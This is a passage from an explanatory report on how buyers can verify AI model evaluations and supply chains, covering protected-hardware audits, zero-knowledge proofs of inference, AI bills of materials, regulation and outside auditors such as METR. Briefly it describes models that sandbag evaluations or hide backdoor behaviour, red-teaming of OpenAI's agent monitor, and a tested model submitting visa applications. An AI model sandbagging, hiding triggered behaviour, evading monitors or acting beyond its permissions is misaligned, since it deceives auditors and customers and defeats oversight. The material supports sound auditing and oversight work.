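Later measurements suggest that even five times was too pessimistic. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors at under 7% for a Llama model with eight billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues also warned that protected environments couldn't span several graphics processors. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run a 229-billion-weight model across several protected processors, losing about 1.5% of the speed with four and 3% with eight.

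Trask and colleagues used this kind of hardware to test a private model with secret questions. In a trial published in November 2026, a protected NVIDIA H100 on Google's cloud ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google doesn't release. One set of questions, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve of AILuminate, a benchmark of dangerous requests run by the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied another set, about harmful content in Singapore.

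Both sides must approve each other's code before the machine runs it, but either side may want to hide part of its code as a trade secret. The design allows this if a program confirms that the hidden part calls only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the machine. In the trial, replacing all of Google's private functions with open ones would have taken too much engineering work. As a result, AVERI, the auditing institute that worked with MLCommons, could not inspect all the code but accepted the arrangement.

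Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the protection would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. In this trial, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders could not rebuild the machine's operating system to confirm its measurement, because each build includes private signing keys. The physical attacks on servers described earlier also show that someone with access to the machine may not need the chip maker's help.

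The trial addressed secrecy more than proof of the score. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff judged them, so the hardware did not verify the scoring. The trial also did not include a serving step, which would let a customer check that Google's public service runs the tested weights. It was still a large advance on a 2024 pilot by the software organisation OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tested the old model GPT-2 on five rows of data. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, are now the main obstacle.

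A separate design with a very similar name, *Attestable Audit* (2026), does include serving. A protected graphics processor runs the benchmark and certifies a score for the hash of the private weights. An open-source server then attests to the hash of the weights it loads, and the customer checks that it matches the hash in the certificate.

All these designs fail if someone can forge the hardware's signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on machines from several chip makers, so customers can choose which result to trust. This makes a score harder to fake but increases the risk of a leak, because an attacker who breaks any one machine can read the weights and the questions.

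### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, a hash-like value that prevents it from changing them later. It then runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the answers to the test questions. Anyone can work out the score from the answers. A customer who later doubts a reply from the service can ask for a proof that the same weights produced it.

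The bank can check such a proof with far less work than running the model. A model mostly multiplies tables of numbers. To check that *C* = *AB*, a checker can choose a random list of numbers *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For tables with *n* rows and columns, that takes 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³, or about 1,700 times fewer if *n* is 5,000. If the checker calculates with remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. Full proof systems apply related random checks to committed numbers, so the bank doesn't need the weights.

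Generating the proof is the slow part. Schnabl and colleagues said that a 2024 scheme for proving evaluations was orders of magnitude slower than theirs, and in 2025 other researchers judged such proofs far too slow for large language models. Two systems released in November 2026 have changed that. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces one of them, FlashProve, as a way to check which model produced a response. The other is Sable, which Solberg, of the company MoonMath.ai, presents in *Sable* (2026).

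| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 19 megabytes | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 megabytes | 19 seconds |

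The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware, and Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Still, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

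FlashProve hides the weights, so it suits companies that keep them private. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that it takes 72 to 94 times the graphics-processor time of running the model normally. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes but covers about 16 million requests. The team verified the protocol mathematically in the proof-checking language Lean but doesn't guarantee that the running code matches the verified version.

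According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. That is enough for a multiple-choice question answered with a single letter, but not for a drafted reply to a customer. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Sable checks the whole reply, including any random choice of words and the point where the model stopped. It doesn't fully hide the weights, so Solberg recommends it for open-weight models.

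Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving a test of 500 such requests would cost about $32 and take 13 hours on one graphics processor. A developer could easily afford that for an evaluation it runs once per model. Proving every reply to customers would make the service dozens of times as expensive, so a host would more likely prove a few replies on request.

### Proving the model that customers use

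FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of the model, whose arithmetic gives identical results on every machine. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and the number of requests the machine handles at once. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

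The effect on test scores can be much smaller. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on a mathematics test. The host still has to serve the integer version, and the evaluation report has to describe that version. An honest host that runs the original may give replies that differ from the ones it can prove.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes proving the ordinary version instead, by checking random samples of its computation against known limits on rounding error. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is bad, *k* random samples all miss it with probability (1 − *σ*)^*k*, just as in sampling for counterfeit chips. Unlike the chip seller, however, a cheating prover can make many proofs in private and publish one that happens to pass. Keeping the total risk below 2^−40 over 2^64 attempts requires each attempt to succeed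 with probability below 2^−104. For *σ* = 0.5, that takes 105 samples from each of the scheme's three separate pools, or 315 in total.

With those settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and always pass. Song considers this acceptable because common ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, affect nearly all of a reply. That limit is too loose for test scores, because changing a few words can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Lowering it to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. The method is also at an earlier stage, needing 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

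### What a verified score leaves open

The three kinds of report give the bank different evidence for each of the five claims.

| Claim | Signed PDF | Test on protected hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer's word | Signed hash | Commitment |
| Prompts and settings | Developer's word | Signed, if the hashed test program contains them | Proved, if the statement includes them |
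| Test data | Developer's word | Signed hash of the questions | Questions named in the statement |
| Scores | Developer's word | Calculated by the measured program | Calculated from proved answers |
| Runs left out | Developer's word | Not covered | Not covered |

A hash of the questions identifies the test, but it doesn't show whether the model had already trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite 2026 research in which such leaks inflated scores more for larger models and larger amounts of leaked data. They use fresh questions on protected hardware, which is a good remedy while the questions stay secret, but that secrecy prevents readers from judging the quality of the questions.

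Running a poor test securely doesn't make it a better test. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, the toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% represent 12 and 13 replies out of 500, which is almost no evidence of which version is safer. Nor can the bank learn from a high MMLU score, even one with a perfect proof, how the model will answer an angry customer.

Preventing selective publication requires a rule about what developers must disclose. A developer could test 20 variants on protected hardware, obtain 20 genuine statements and show the bank only the best. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol publishes a statement when each protected machine starts, before anyone uploads a model. An outsider could count these startup statements and notice that some had no result, but they don't identify the model or its developer. If an auditor keeps the test questions secret, the developer can't run the test without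 the auditor knowing. The auditor could then insist on permission to publish every result before agreeing to test a model.

Neither method detects a model that behaves differently when tested. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a backdoored model can perform well in every test that lacks its trigger. Deceiving an auditor this way doesn't require swapping models after the audit, because one set of weights can contain both behaviours. The audited hash will therefore match the hash of the model the bank receives.

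## Supplier audits, bills of materials and incident reports for AI models

Even with a verified score, the bank may want to know how the developer made the model, including where the training data came from, who could have altered the weights before release, and what other versions the developer tested. The model's files contain little evidence of any of this, so the bank needs written records from the supplier, or somebody who can read the supplier's internal logs and question its staff. Upstage, for example, used its training records to respond to the accusation that it had built its model from a Chinese one.

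Records can be false, as Panasonic Industry's were, so they are most useful where the bank can compare them with something else.

### The G7's fields for an AI bill of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and their origins. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries, published the minimum such a list should include for an AI system. The document describes 50 fields in seven groups, called clusters.

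| Cluster | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the bill, when and with which tool; the author's signature |
| System level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, description (including lineage), training, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, content, hash, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
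| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics; operational figures such as uptime |

If the contractor attaches such a bill to its banking model, the bank can check some of the entries itself but has to trust the contractor on others.

| Entry | What the bank can compare it with | What it must take on trust |
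|---|---|---|
| Model hash | The downloaded file | Nothing, for the files the hash covers |
| Size, architecture and tokenizer | The weights, configuration and tokenizer files | Very little |
| Lineage | The named parent's weights, using a lineage test | Whether another fine-tune came in between |
| Training data | The dataset's hash, if the data is public | Whether the contractor trained on that data and nothing else |
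| Training methods | Usually nothing | Nearly everything |
| Security metrics | The bank's own run of the same test, if it is public | Results of private tests |
| Uptime and speed | The service's performance once the bank is using it | Earlier figures |

The hash is the most useful entry, but an author who doesn't have the file may enter "unknown". The working group also lets the author choose whether to hash the weights, the model file or something else related to the model, but a hash of the weights alone would not cover the chat template.

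There is no dedicated field for lineage. The author mentions the parent model in the general description, along with the model's abilities and limitations, and can use another field to record that one component is largely derived from another. The working group doesn't ask for the parent's hash with its name, so "fine-tuned from Qwen" could refer to any of several files. There is also no field for how somebody quantized a model, which the bank would need to know to rebuild the 4-bit copy from the volunteer's bill.

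One of the two performance fields is for security tests, such as resistance to manipulation, and the other is for figures such as uptime, delay and the time taken to resolve incidents. Neither corresponds to the bank's evaluation report. There is no field for accuracy on banking questions, though the author can link to a model card that reports it. The bank would then have to check whether the card describes the same file.

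The person who signs a bill of materials may not have made the model. For example, the volunteer could copy the contractor's model card into a bill and sign it without knowing anything about the model's training.

A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, a bank with bills for all its AI systems can search those bills for the model's name and hash instead of asking every supplier. The working group says a bill doesn't provide enough security on its own and should be connected to tools that track vulnerabilities.

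### Questions for vendors

The eight-nation guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners recommends that organisations require bills of materials for both AI and ordinary software. It also lists ten "key questions" about suppliers' data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The questions are open-ended, so a supplier can answer "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" by saying it follows good security practice, which gives the bank nothing to check. The bank would learn more by asking for evidence with each answer.

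| Topic of the question | Evidence the bank could request |
|---|---|
| Source and quality of the training data | A list of datasets with their hashes and licences |
| Tampering with the data | Records of who changed each dataset and when |
| Safety of the saved model file | A format that can't run code, and scan results for the exact file |
| Malicious changes to the model | A signed manifest of every file and a signed record of the training |
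| Weaknesses at the supplier's own suppliers | Their names, and the contracts that require them to report incidents |

The right-hand column applies checks from earlier sections and is not part of the guidance. Even good evidence may answer only part of a question. For example, a supplier's change record does not cover changes made before the supplier obtained the data.

NCSC-NZ also advises buyers to put security requirements in their contracts, including a right to audit the supplier. Suppliers should have to report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. The bank can negotiate such terms with the contractor and the hosting company if it pays them. It has no contract with the volunteer, who can ignore its questions, and may have none with the developer of a free model. The bank's right to audit therefore covers only part of the supply chain, unless the hosting company agrees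 to make its own copy from the contractor's files.

### What the law requires

None of this guidance is law. The G7 working group describes its fields as not mandatory. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies updated their list of fields for software in general, adding a component's hash and the author's signature. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) states that the list also applies to AI software but creates no new requirements.

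The European Union does impose such a legal duty through its Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation, as CISA notes. As adopted in 2024, the Act imposes this duty from December 2027. Manufacturers must show the bill to the authorities on request but needn't give it to customers. The duty doesn't cover the G7's fields for AI. The Act also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, which would probably include the volunteer's copy.

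The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, regulates the developers of general-purpose models more directly. They must document how they trained and tested a model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The adopted text doesn't list a hash among the required information. It also exempts developers from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

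A contractor who fine-tunes a model usually takes on none of these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, the contractor generally takes them on only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand banking letters uses a tiny fraction of that. The law therefore requires the most paperwork from the largest developers, while the bank mainly wants to know what happened to the model afterwards.

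### The White House accord on outside auditors

Some of those large developers have also promised to accept outside oversight. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

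By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should also have met by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are meant to cover.

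Each company will hire its own auditor, so it will presumably pay the auditor and negotiate what the auditor can examine. The dated commitments that Stan lists don't address payment or scope, and they don't require anyone to publish the findings. One stated purpose of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could assess those controls well without checking whether the weights a company releases are the ones it tested. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is not among the six companies.

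### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has done several such reviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised them.

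Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but still can't check the reasoning. GAO's report on counterfeit chips, by contrast, shows which tests each part failed.

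Unlike Panasonic Industry's auditors, METR worked from original data, but Anthropic could still limit what METR examined. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, midway through the assessment and before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR announced on its *Updates* page in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is less dependent on clients than a commercial auditor. However, it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

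The terms have differed from one METR review to another.

| Review in 2026 | Evidence METR used | What the company could do before publication | Effect on the published review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, from February | Internal models and non-public records | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
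| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, October | Only Anthropic's internal version of that report | Block publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes of wording |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

The details of the pilot come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and a thread in which METR said the companies had no editorial control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they began the October review under older terms than those for METR's staff inside the company. They had to assess Anthropic's argument using evidence that Anthropic had chosen.

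Anthropic has since said, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that outside evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. The company said it was giving METR's team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, but outsiders can't repeat an analysis if its data is secret.

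Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges also points to social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, some of whom share an office, whereas an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw.

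METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, as the objection says, but it has published conclusions that Anthropic would not have welcomed, and customers can learn from these disagreements. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

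Auditors can also test a company's systems directly. In October 2026 METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

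Companies have some reason to limit what auditors take away, because auditors can be attacked too. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its systems from outside. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

These reviews help the public judge the risks of a developer's most advanced work, but the bank could not use them to check whether an evaluation report describes the file on the hub. It would need an auditor to compare the report with the original test logs, hash the weights used in the test and look for results the developer left out. South Korea's review of training logs came closer to such an audit, and the government could insist on the review because it was paying for the models.

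### Authorised sources

US defence contractors must buy electronic parts from approved kinds of supplier where they can. For AI models, NCSC-NZ recommends using "trusted and reputable providers where possible" and treating everything from the web as untrusted. It also advises organisations to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. A bank, for example, can enforce this among its staff by blocking downloads of any model file whose hash isn't in the register.

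A rule that the bank could use only the developer's own files would be harder to follow, because other people make most of the compressed copies. A bank that needs a small copy is therefore in a similar position to a contractor looking for an obsolete chip, except that the original model is still available, so the bank can make its own compressed copy.

### Incident reports

In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the US government had told AI companies to report incidents. The White House task force took this first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the authorities. From September 2026, the adopted text of the Cyber Resilience Act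 requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

All of these reports go from a company to a government, but GIDEP, the Pentagon's database of suspect parts, also lets one buyer warn the others. In 2024 MITRE, an American nonprofit, set up a similar voluntary programme for AI, through which organisations exchange anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database, also voluntary, collects public reports, many of them from the news, but these usually describe harm rather than identify a suspect file.

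A shared list of malicious model files could be more precise than a list of suspect chips, because a hash identifies every exact copy of a file. KIberblick found the poisoned model in Ollama's library by matching its hash. An attacker can avoid a match by changing a single byte, so a useful report would also include the account's name, the altered template and the hash of the hidden program.

### Who pays for a bad model

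US law stopped defence contractors from charging the government to replace counterfeit parts, with some later exceptions. But open-weight models often come under licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which provide the files "as is", without a warranty, so the bank would probably recover nothing from the developer or the volunteer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, and wouldn't cover a company's cost of replacing a model.

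The bank therefore has to settle this in its contracts with the contractor and the hosting company. Replacing the file is much easier than replacing chips in 500 cockpit displays, but the bank would also have to repeat its tests and review the letters the bad model had drafted. If the contract made the host pay for that work whenever it loaded a file with the wrong hash, the host would have a financial reason to check the file first.
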